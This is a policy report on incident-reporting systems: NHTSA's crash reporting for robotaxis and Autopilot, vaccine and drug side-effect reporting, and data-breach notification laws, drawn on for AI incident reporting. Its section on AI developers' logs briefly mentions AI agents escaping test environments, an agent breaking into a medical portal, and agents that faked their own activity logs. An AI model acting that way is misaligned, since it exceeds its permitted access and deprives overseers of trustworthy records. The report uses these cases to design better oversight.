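California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October. In November the company recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so they would stay still after a similar collision. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order in September 2024. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits did far more damage to the business. General Motors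 stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

NHTSA could punish the omission because video captured the full sequence and the victim's severe injuries made the crash impossible to ignore. A misleading account of a minor crash with no outside witness would be much harder to catch. Checking only whether reports arrive on time is too weak a test of compliance, since Cruise would have passed it.

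### Supplying the missing miles

NHTSA does not collect the distance that each company's vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate crash rates from its files alone. In its notice, NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. That is a reasonable defence if the only purpose is to find defects, because a single crash can reveal a defect, whatever the mileage. But the reports are a poor basis for deciding whether automated cars need stricter rules than human drivers, or whether one design is safer than another.

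Researchers at Waymo filled this gap for their own company in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported under the order by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel, then compared the results with human crash rates in the same cities, calculated from police records. To make the comparison fairer, they corrected for injury crashes that people never report to the police and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drove most.

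Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. For crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, the estimated reduction was 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer of these serious crashes is strong, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because so few occurred.

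Deaths are rarer still, at roughly 1.26 per 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, average human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles, with about a 49% chance of causing none. A robotaxi company could therefore drive that far without a fatal crash even if its cars were no safer than the average driver.

The study's obvious weakness is that Waymo employees wrote it using Waymo's mileage data. Outsiders can check the crash reports but must largely trust the company on mileage. The result also can't be extended to competitors that publish less. NHTSA says it can ask a company for mileage during an investigation, but this covers only companies it already suspects of having a problem.

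A low average crash rate can also hide a fault in how a fleet handles one kind of situation. A fleet may injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still drive dangerously around school buses, as Waymo's did.

### What led to the investigations and recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a safety defect in vehicles already on the road. For automated driving, the correction is usually a software update. Even a recall that covers millions of vehicles is not a general rule, because it binds one company and concerns one defect.

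The largest recall concerned Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 August 2021, six weeks after it issued the order. It did so because it had identified 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had crashed at the scenes of earlier emergencies, for example into parked fire engines, and not because of the order. Crash reports arrived during the investigation, and NHTSA eventually examined 956 crashes. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the agency set aside slightly more than half of them, for reasons that included missing data, Autopilot not being in use, and another party being at fault.

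InsideEVs breaks down the remaining 467 crashes. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. When NHTSA closed the case, it concluded that at least 13 crashes in the investigation were fatal and apparently involved drivers misusing the system in foreseeable ways. It also found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do.

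Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 after discussions with NHTSA, according to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It covered about two million vehicles. The software update added warnings and checks on driver attention, and it suspended the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the remedy worked. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

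The Autopilot recall came 28 months after the investigation began and almost six years after the first of the 11 crashes. The order probably helped by supplying many more cases than NHTSA would otherwise have found, and the agency says Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations. But NHTSA had grounds to act on Autopilot before the first report arrived.

Reports of minor crashes were most useful in an earlier Waymo case. In May 2024 NHTSA began an investigation based on 22 reports of Waymo vehicles crashing or apparently breaking traffic laws. Some had hit gates, chains and parked cars that a competent driver would have seen. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over 16 collisions with such barriers. It had already updated the software. None of these collisions injured anyone, and news databases would have missed most of them, but together they revealed a fault. The 2025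 amendment sensibly kept the duty to report such collisions, even when they do little damage.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that Waymo vehicles had broken traffic laws around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December and said it had finished installing the corrected software in mid-November.

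The correction does not seem to have fully worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the recorded violations had happened after the company said the update was complete. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If there were none, the crash-reporting order would not have produced any reports about the problem. NHTSA knows about it largely because school districts kept their own records.

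Waymo's problems on freeways also became known without a crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's robotaxis from state freeways in November 2026. The department said that three had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and that another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic. The company said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. The cars are staying off freeways because no final correction is available.

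These were serious near misses, since a closed freeway lane may have people working in it. Commenters had asked NHTSA in the spring of 2026 to collect reports of near misses, and the agency declined. A short list of reportable events, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane, would be almost as objective as an air bag deployment. An open-ended duty to report near misses would be hard to apply, because companies would have to decide what counts as nearly crashing.

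### Five years without a driving standard

NHTSA's general rules, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, bind every manufacturer. None of them yet specifies how an automated driving system must behave on the road, so no binding federal standard for automated driving has been based on the crash reports.

The agency changed other standards in March 2022, when it issued a final rule on protecting the occupants of vehicles without steering wheels or other manual controls (Carrier Management, 2022). The rule is binding and applies to automated vehicles, but NHTSA had proposed it in 2020, before the order existed. It adapted existing crash protection requirements to cars with no driver's seat and was not a response to a pattern in how automated cars drive.

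The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly continue this work. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to amend the standards for gear selection, windscreen defrosting and wiping, and lighting in vehicles that no human will drive. In 2026 it proposed to remove the requirement for a brake pedal in such vehicles while keeping the limits on stopping distance. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that the agency proposed further lighting specifications in October. Crash reports are not needed to show that a car without a driver has no obvious use for a mirror or a brake pedal. The evidence for these changes comes mainly from engineering research into how to test the vehicles against existing requirements.

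A planned rule on driving behaviour is closer to the second half of the two-step plan. NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies" that an automated vehicle must have and tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said in July 2026 that he hoped to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) presents the effort as a response to recent incidents involving construction zones, school buses and emergency crews. Incidents have therefore influenced the agenda, but many were not crashes and fell outside the reporting order.

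The Office of Management and Budget lists the rulemaking as "prerule", with a first request for public comment scheduled for October 2026, before NHTSA has proposed any text. The same entry classifies the rule as deregulatory, partly because a national approach is meant to replace the differing state requirements that companies now face. If NHTSA meets Morrison's target, the standard will arrive about seven and a half years after the original order.

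Some of that delay is political, but some is technical. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective, and Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. NHTSA can learn from an incident report that a robotaxi drove past a school bus, but not how far away the bus should be in a test, how bright the daylight should be, or how many successful stops are enough. After five years of crash reports, the agency still needs separate research to turn known failures into tests. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry body to gather data for the first performance standards.

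NHTSA also plans to write the reporting order into its permanent regulations. Unless it does so or renews the order, the duty to report will lapse in April 2028, about nine months before Morrison's target date for the driving standard.

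## Side-effect reports for medicines, vaccines and medical devices

Nobody seems to have estimated what share of AI incidents gets reported, but medical researchers have been estimating that share for side effects for decades. Their figures run from under 1% to 76%, depending on the product, the harm and who was looking. Such patchy reporting still helped American officials halt the use of a dangerous vaccine within a year of licensing it, but it did little to expose a painkiller that probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks and cardiac deaths.

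In the United States, anyone can send a report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly run. An adverse event is any medical problem that follows a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Similar systems cover medicines and medical devices. All of them are passive, meaning they rely on others to submit reports, although the law requires manufacturers to do so.

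### Comparing reports with medical records

The most direct way to measure a reporting fraction is to compare the rate of reports with the rate of cases in a population whose medical records researchers can search. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) did this in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, using the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which the CDC and several large healthcare organisations link vaccinations to later diagnoses. After the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the Datalink showed 5.14 cases of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) per million doses, while VAERS received 1.31 reports per million, a reporting fraction of 25%.

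The fraction was between 13% and 27% for anaphylaxis after most vaccines. The exception was the 2009 pandemic H1N1 influenza vaccine, at 76%. Health officials had promoted VAERS heavily during the pandemic, which may explain the difference. But the Datalink rate for that vaccine works out to only three cases in 1.4 million doses, and one more case would have lowered the fraction to 57%.

Miller and colleagues also compared military and civilian reporting for the same vaccine. They estimated that VAERS received reports of 55% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. They suggest that the military's policy on reporting to VAERS may explain the difference. These estimates also rest on few reports, five military and eight civilian. Mild harms rarely get reported. Rosenthal and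 Chen, whose 1995 study Miller and colleagues cite, found that VAERS received reports of under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, compared with 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine.

The fraction of cases reported is usually lower for medicines. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with more intensive data collection. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. One report could represent about six cases at one end of that range and 50 at the other. The median was lower, but still 85%, in the 19 studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

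Newer figures are similar. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite estimates that 6% to 10% of reactions get reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives two extremes in reporting rates for severe skin reactions. Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which sheets of skin die and peel away. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients. Reporting rates vary too much, even for harms that no doctor could overlook, for any single multiplier to convert the number of drug reports into the number of cases.

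### Capture–recapture

Researchers who lack complete records can use capture–recapture to estimate the total number of cases. Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues (2001) did this for RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, in *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*. The vaccine caused some infants to develop intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The researchers matched VAERS reports with cases from two other studies, using details such as birth date, state and date of diagnosis. They found 84 cases in all, including 35 matches, and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of the true total.

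Treating the two studies as one list, those results fit roughly this split:

| | Found by the studies | Missed by the studies |
|---|---|---|
| In VAERS | 35 | 10 |
| Not in VAERS | 39 | unknown |

VAERS had 35 of the studies' 74 cases, or 47%. If the lists are independent, VAERS also had about 47% of all cases, so its 45 cases imply a total of about 95. *Legionnaires' disease*, a Belgian study, gives a formula for the number of cases missing from both lists, which multiplies the number found only on one list by the number found only on the other, then divides by the number on both. Here that is 10 × 39 ÷ 35, or about 11 cases. The small-sample formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84 to 105 for the total, so VAERS received between 43% and 53% of cases.

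That interval allows for chance but not for dependence between the lists. Suppose 200 infants fall ill, half of them severely, and each list includes 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Each list then has 100 cases, and they should share about 68 (64 severe and 4 mild). The method gives a total of 100 × 100 ÷ 68, or 147, and a reporting fraction of 68%, when the true fraction is 50%. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because dependence can't be detected with only two.

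### Late reports on medical devices

Some reports arrive months late, when they are less useful. Medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after they learn of a death, serious injury or malfunction. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) summarises a study of 4.4 million such reports, which the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

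About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, demonstrably missed the deadline. BMJ Group's figure of more than 1.2 million is too high because it includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, many of which manufacturers may have sent on time. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the 600,000 late reports, so most companies evidently could meet the deadline. Reports were late more often for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%), so anyone comparing recent counts would have underestimated the problems with high-risk devices the most.

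The researchers had to rely on each manufacturer's own account of when it learned of an event. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because foam inside them was breaking down. According to MedTech Dive, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

### Why health workers stay silent

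Doctors, nurses and pharmacists leave most side effects unreported, even though they have less to gain than manufacturers from hiding them. García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of why they don't report. The table shows how many studies found each reason and the average share of respondents who gave it in those studies.

| Reason | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
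| Lack of time, interest or motivation | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are already well understood | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| No reporting form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |

In these studies, fear of legal trouble is a less important reason for not reporting than ignorance and lack of time. However, none of the studies described the people who didn't respond, who may be the least likely to report anything. The findings are also a poor guide to AI developers, whose lawyers know the reporting rules. They probably apply better to the users and victims of AI systems, who may not know that a reporting scheme exists or that an AI system was involved.

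Training increases the reporting of side effects. In the five randomised trials pooled in *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, training made the odds of reporting 4.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.1). But the effect can fade. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, staff at a medical centre that ran lectures and sent reminders reported 74 times as many reactions as staff at two control centres, but then gradually reported fewer.

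Software can help detect and report side effects. *Advanced Clinical Decision Support for Vaccine Adverse Event Detection and Reporting* describes a program that searched electronic health records for possible vaccine reactions and sent clinicians 1,385 messages. Clinicians confirmed only 16 events for VAERS, and the program automatically sent another 16 that were highly probable. Even so, the odds of a report were 30 times as high as before the program was introduced.

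Each of these improvements makes it harder to compare reports over time. Reports to the EU's drug database rose after a 2012 change in the law. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the rise mainly to non-serious reports from the public, so the increase doesn't mean that European medicines became more dangerous.

### Finding a signal in incomplete reports

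Regulators can avoid part of this problem by looking at the mix of reports instead of the total. In disproportionality analysis, they check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, give Dutch figures for diclofenac, a common painkiller, and anaphylaxis. Combining their figures for men and women gives this table:

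| | Anaphylactic reaction | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac | 30 | 512 |
| All other drugs | 91 | 16,766 |

Anaphylaxis accounts for 5.5% of the reports about diclofenac and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio:

**(30 ÷ 512) ÷ (91 ÷ 16,766) ≈ 10.8**

The 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 16. Analysts often flag a drug and a harm for investigation if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, and diclofenac easily meets both conditions. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* applies the same rule to a pair of cancer drugs.

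The calculation doesn't require the number of people who took the drug, and the result can be accurate despite a lot of underreporting. In the invented example below, the true odds ratio is 10, and 5% of cases get reported unless the row lists a different rate.

| | Drug X, harm Y | Drug X, other harms | Other drugs, harm Y | Other drugs, other harms | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
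| 5% of all cases reported | 10 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Drug X is new, so doctors report 10% of all its harms | 20 | 200 | 50 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Harm Y is severe, so doctors report 20% of it for every drug | 40 | 100 | 200 | 5,000 | 10 |
| News stories link X to Y, so doctors report 20% of that pair | 40 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Doctors expect Y from X and report 0.5% of that pair | 1 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1 |

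Attention to one harm from one drug can create a false alarm or hide a real danger, whereas attention to a drug or a harm in general cancels out. Van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as an example. Doctors rarely report it after chemotherapy, where everyone expects it, but report it fairly often after terbinafine, which many people use to treat a cosmetic nail infection.

Even an accurate ratio is only a reason to investigate. In the same Dutch data, reports that mentioned diuretics were more likely to mention signs of heart failure (odds ratio 1.58), which is unsurprising because doctors prescribe diuretics to treat heart failure. The method would also miss a drug that doubled every kind of harm, because the mix of reports would stay the same.

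### Two vaccines and a painkiller

RotaShield went on sale in the United States in 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception among vaccinated infants, and the CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine. In its notice that month, the CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance within a week of a dose. VAERS had only 11 such reports for the same period, but officials knew that many cases might not have been reported. Verstraeten and colleagues later estimated that VAERS received reports of 47% of cases, which implies about 23 cases for those 11 reports. The share reported by July may have been lower, because the suspension probably prompted doctors to report older cases afterwards.

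The timing also raised suspicion, since most of the cases had followed within a week of a dose. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield later in 1999, after other studies had confirmed the risk (*Vaccine Safety Resources for Nurses*). The risk was about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

There was less evidence against Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, but it was more distinctive. On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended pausing its use because of six reports among about 6.8 million doses. All six reports were of women with blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The two conditions very rarely occur together, and European regulators had just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's similar vaccine. Officials used the ten-day pause to tell doctors how to recognise and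 treat the condition, and had confirmed 15 cases by its end. In July the FDA added a warning about Guillain-Barré syndrome, after VAERS showed that it was reported at a higher rate than for the mRNA vaccines.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the rate of a common harm. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw it in September 2004, patients on rofecoxib had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for patients on placebo. Among 10,000 people taking it for a year, that means 78 events that would have happened anyway and 72 that the drug caused. Doctors could not tell which events the drug had caused, and few had reason to suspect it because heart attacks are common at the age when people take arthritis drugs.

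The reporting system was only partly to blame. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with rofecoxib (Vioxx) than with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the FDA did not add the finding to the drug's label until 2002. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. Vioxx was sold for more than five years even though it caused harm around 70 times as often as RotaShield, which was in use for less than a year and harmed one infant in 10,000.

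### Searching for cases

Active surveillance is the usual way to detect harms like those of rofecoxib. Analysts search health records for everyone who took a product and compare their diagnoses with those of similar people who didn't. This doesn't depend on a doctor suspecting the product, and the records show who took it as well as who became ill. Graham and colleagues did this with the records of 1.4 million patients at the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente, but only after rofecoxib had been on sale for years. The FDA has since built a national system for such searches. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants*, a study from the system's pilot programme, Mini-Sentinel, describes the system as a complement to existing methods.

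The history of later rotavirus vaccines shows why the FDA still needs passive reports. The United States began using RotaTeq in 2006. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts that two analyses of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, with data up to 2008 and 2010, found no increase in intussusception. An early review of 160 VAERS reports also found no overall increase, but it found a cluster of cases in the first week after vaccination. Surveillance in several countries eventually found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants given RotaTeq or another rotavirus vaccine. A database of 200,000 vaccinated infants would contain only 2 to 12 extra cases, which could easily be missed because of chance variation. VAERS covers the whole country, so it can provide hints of harms too rare to detect in a smaller, better set of records.

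### What AI developers' logs could add

Some AI incidents are as distinctive as the six blood clots. When an agent breaks into a named company's servers, a few reports can justify action, regardless of what share of incidents gets reported. A chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice than its predecessor is more like rofecoxib, because some of its users would have fallen ill anyway and few will blame the chatbot. A regulator could wait years for a report that clearly shows the problem.

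Disproportionality analysis could help with the distinctive cases. Suppose escapes from test environments make up 10 of one developer's 200 reports and 10 of the other developers' 2,000. The odds ratio is about 10, and it would stay the same if that developer reported every kind of incident at half its competitors' rate. But it would fall if the developer withheld escapes more than other incidents, which it might do because escapes are among the incidents most likely to attract a lawsuit.

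For diffuse harms, developers' activity logs are the nearest equivalent to health records. OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by searching such logs, and no outsider had reported it. Logs also contain the exposure data that incident reports lack, so a regulator could use them to measure a reporting fraction. Suppose a developer runs its agents ten million times in a year and reports 100 incidents. Suppose also that independent reviewers check 100,000 randomly chosen runs and find 20 incidents that met the reporting rule. That implies about 2,000 incidents across all ten million runs and a reporting fraction of 5%. Allowing for chance, the fraction is probably between 3% and 8%.

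A random sample would usually miss the rarest events. If one run in a million ends in a serious break-in, 100,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of including one. Reviewers would have to search every run for specific signs, such as connections to outside servers, and would need to know those signs in advance. Logs also end where the conversation or task ends. They might show that a chatbot gave bad medical advice, but not whether the user followed it and fell ill, so researchers would need to link them to health records, which raises privacy problems. And when people run openly released models on their own computers, the developer has no logs to search.

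Access to records also differs, because an AI developer owns both the product and the records, whereas the healthcare organisations in the Vaccine Safety Datalink do not make the vaccines they monitor. A harder problem is that AI agents, unlike drugs, can tamper with the records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs. Searching only the developer's records might miss such an attack, so investigators would also need records that the agents could not change, such as network logs kept on separate systems.

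## Data breach and cyber incident notification

California had a law on reporting failures before SB 53. Since July 2003, organisations that lose Californians' personal data have had to tell the people affected. Every other state has since adopted a similar law, so the United States has more than twenty years of evidence on what compulsory notices reveal, whether they reduce harm and how often they lead to binding security rules.

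### California's law and the ChoicePoint breach

In 2002 an intruder got into a data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 California state employees, and the state took weeks to tell them. The legislature passed SB 1386 later that year. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, attributed its success to a spelling error, a news story on page three and "the personal experiences of 120 state legislators", among other accidents. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) quote him in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, the best-known study of these laws. Simitian said he wanted to help people protect themselves and give companies a reason to improve their security. He did not list gathering evidence for later rules as an aim.

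In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal records, wrote to about 35,000 Californians whose details it had sold to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. Only California required such a letter at the time. After attorneys general elsewhere complained, the company also wrote to people in the rest of the country, and the total eventually reached 163,000. The case showed that people in the other 49 states could have their data exposed without being told. It also revealed an unexpected kind of breach, in which the criminals signed up as ordinary customers instead of hacking in.

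ChoicePoint settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2006, paying $10 million in penalties and $5 million for victims and agreeing to outside security audits for 20 years. Like a vehicle recall, the settlement bound only one company.

State legislatures mostly responded with more notification laws. Eight took effect in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and by the end of 2009 only five states had none. The last two, Alabama and South Dakota, followed in 2018 (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*). Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not adopt these laws sooner. Legislators were probably reacting to a national scandal and copying one another more than responding to measured harm in their own states.

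### Notices to victims, investors and regulators

American law now requires three kinds of notice, which give rule-makers different evidence.

| Recipient | Main example | What triggers the notice | What rule-makers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | State breach laws | Loss or theft of personal data | How many breaches are known, and what data they exposed |
| Investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | An incident that the company judges material | Which incidents did serious damage to listed companies |
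| A government agency, in confidence | Federal cyber incident reporting law of 2022 (CIRCIA), not yet in force | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | How attackers got in, and whether separate attacks are connected |

Each kind of notice misses incidents that another would catch. If ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) halts a factory without exposing personal data, state law may not require the company to notify anyone. A privately owned hospital has no public shareholders to inform. Letters to victims also have to make sense to laypeople, so they often describe a breach only in general terms.

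The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, adopted its rule in July 2023. It gave listed companies four business days to disclose an incident, starting when the company itself decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Because the disclosure is public, it can alert other attackers while the company is still repairing the damage. CIRCIA reports are confidential, which avoids that problem, but outside researchers can't check them.

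### The effect on identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to test whether breach notification laws achieved SB 1386's first aim, protecting consumers. Their data covered all 50 states in half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, a total of 800 observations. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in complaints after one state's law took effect with the change in states that had no law yet. They also adjusted for unemployment, income and other types of fraud.

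A 2008 draft, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect of notification laws on identity theft (iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*). A later version estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. The final article, which Romanosky and colleagues published in 2011, put the reduction at 6.1%.

The 5.7% reduction is larger than it sounds because it applies to all identity theft complaints, and the researchers cite an estimate that company breaches cause at most 30% of known identity thefts. If so, the laws prevented about a fifth of the thefts they could have affected (5.7 ÷ 30 = 19%). Letters alone seem unlikely to have done this, since fewer than 10% of ChoicePoint's victims accepted free credit monitoring, and 44% of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored a breach letter. Either companies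 improved their security considerably, or the true effect is near the bottom of the interval.

The researchers suspected that the benefit faded as people grew tired of notices. They estimated the benefit at 3.1% one year after adoption and 2.4% after 18 months or more, but only the first estimate was statistically significant. The two estimates are too close to show that the benefit faded. Vaaler and Greenwood offer better evidence of fading, since they found a reduction in identity theft from 2005 to 2010 but none from 2005 to 2019.

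The details of a breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft figures had followed a similar path before the adoption, and measured how far the state's figures then differed from the mix.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
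|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must notify consumers by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Companies must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The state's first breach law, of any kind | −5.6% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The first result is encouraging for people who want AI developers to report to a government office. But Kesari could not identify why notifying a regulator helped, and states that require it may also have more active attorneys general. The last result suggests that too many notices can do harm, perhaps by making people pay less attention to the ones that matter. This gives only limited support to a narrow reporting threshold like SB 53's, because a government office, unlike a consumer, can hire more staff to read reports.

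### Whether companies became more secure

Disclosure is supposed to improve security mainly by making companies fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, using the 2014 breach at Home Depot, an American home improvement chain. Criminals took 56 million card numbers over several months, and the company was apparently unaware until the journalist Brian Krebs reported the breach.

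The researchers used one bank's debit card transactions at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks to test whether customers punished the company for its data breach. If they did, sales should have fallen most where it was easy to shop elsewhere, so the researchers compared the 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with the 114 that didn't. Sales did not fall more at the stores near a Lowe's, and the researchers concluded that disclosure laws may be ineffective.

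Their sales data are too noisy to support that conclusion. The estimated effect was about zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 16% to a rise of roughly 19%, so it includes a 10% loss of sales, which would be serious for any retailer. The result for store visits is more informative because it rules out a fall of more than about 5%. Other evidence also suggests that the commercial penalty is small. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell only briefly, by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a breach.

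A notification law makes more breaches public, so the number of reported breaches can stay level even if breaches become rarer. Romanosky and colleagues avoided breach counts for this reason. Vaaler and Greenwood did count breaches, using a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, and found no decrease in their number or size between 2005 and 2019.

Other researchers also compared companies before and after states passed their laws, and found a significant reduction in breaches. This reduction is harder to dismiss, because better reporting should have raised the count. They also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Since the results of careful studies conflict, the effect on security is probably real at some companies but too small or uneven to show clearly in national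 totals.

### Breaches that stay hidden

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) describes three ways a breach can stay out of public view. The company may not detect it, may detect it but notify nobody, or may notify the people affected without the news spreading further. At the time, 22 states required companies to notify the attorney general, but only seven published the details.

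Many more breaches become publicly known when states publish the notification letters they receive. In 2014, letters published by the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont accounted for about 40% of the breaches on the most comprehensive national list, although those states had only 14% of the country's companies. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of publication, because a company based in Texas must also notify California if it loses Californians' data. The national list had 783 breaches that year and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had 330, so Vaaler and Greenwood, who used the Clearinghouse's list, were working with a particularly incomplete count.

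Some breaches also went unreported because 39 states did not require a company to notify anyone if it concluded that harm was unlikely. Bisogni and colleagues found that states with this exemption had fewer reported breaches. They also found that retailers and other general businesses had the lowest breach rate of any sector but the highest share of breaches caused by hacking. They suspect that these companies fail to detect many of their breaches.

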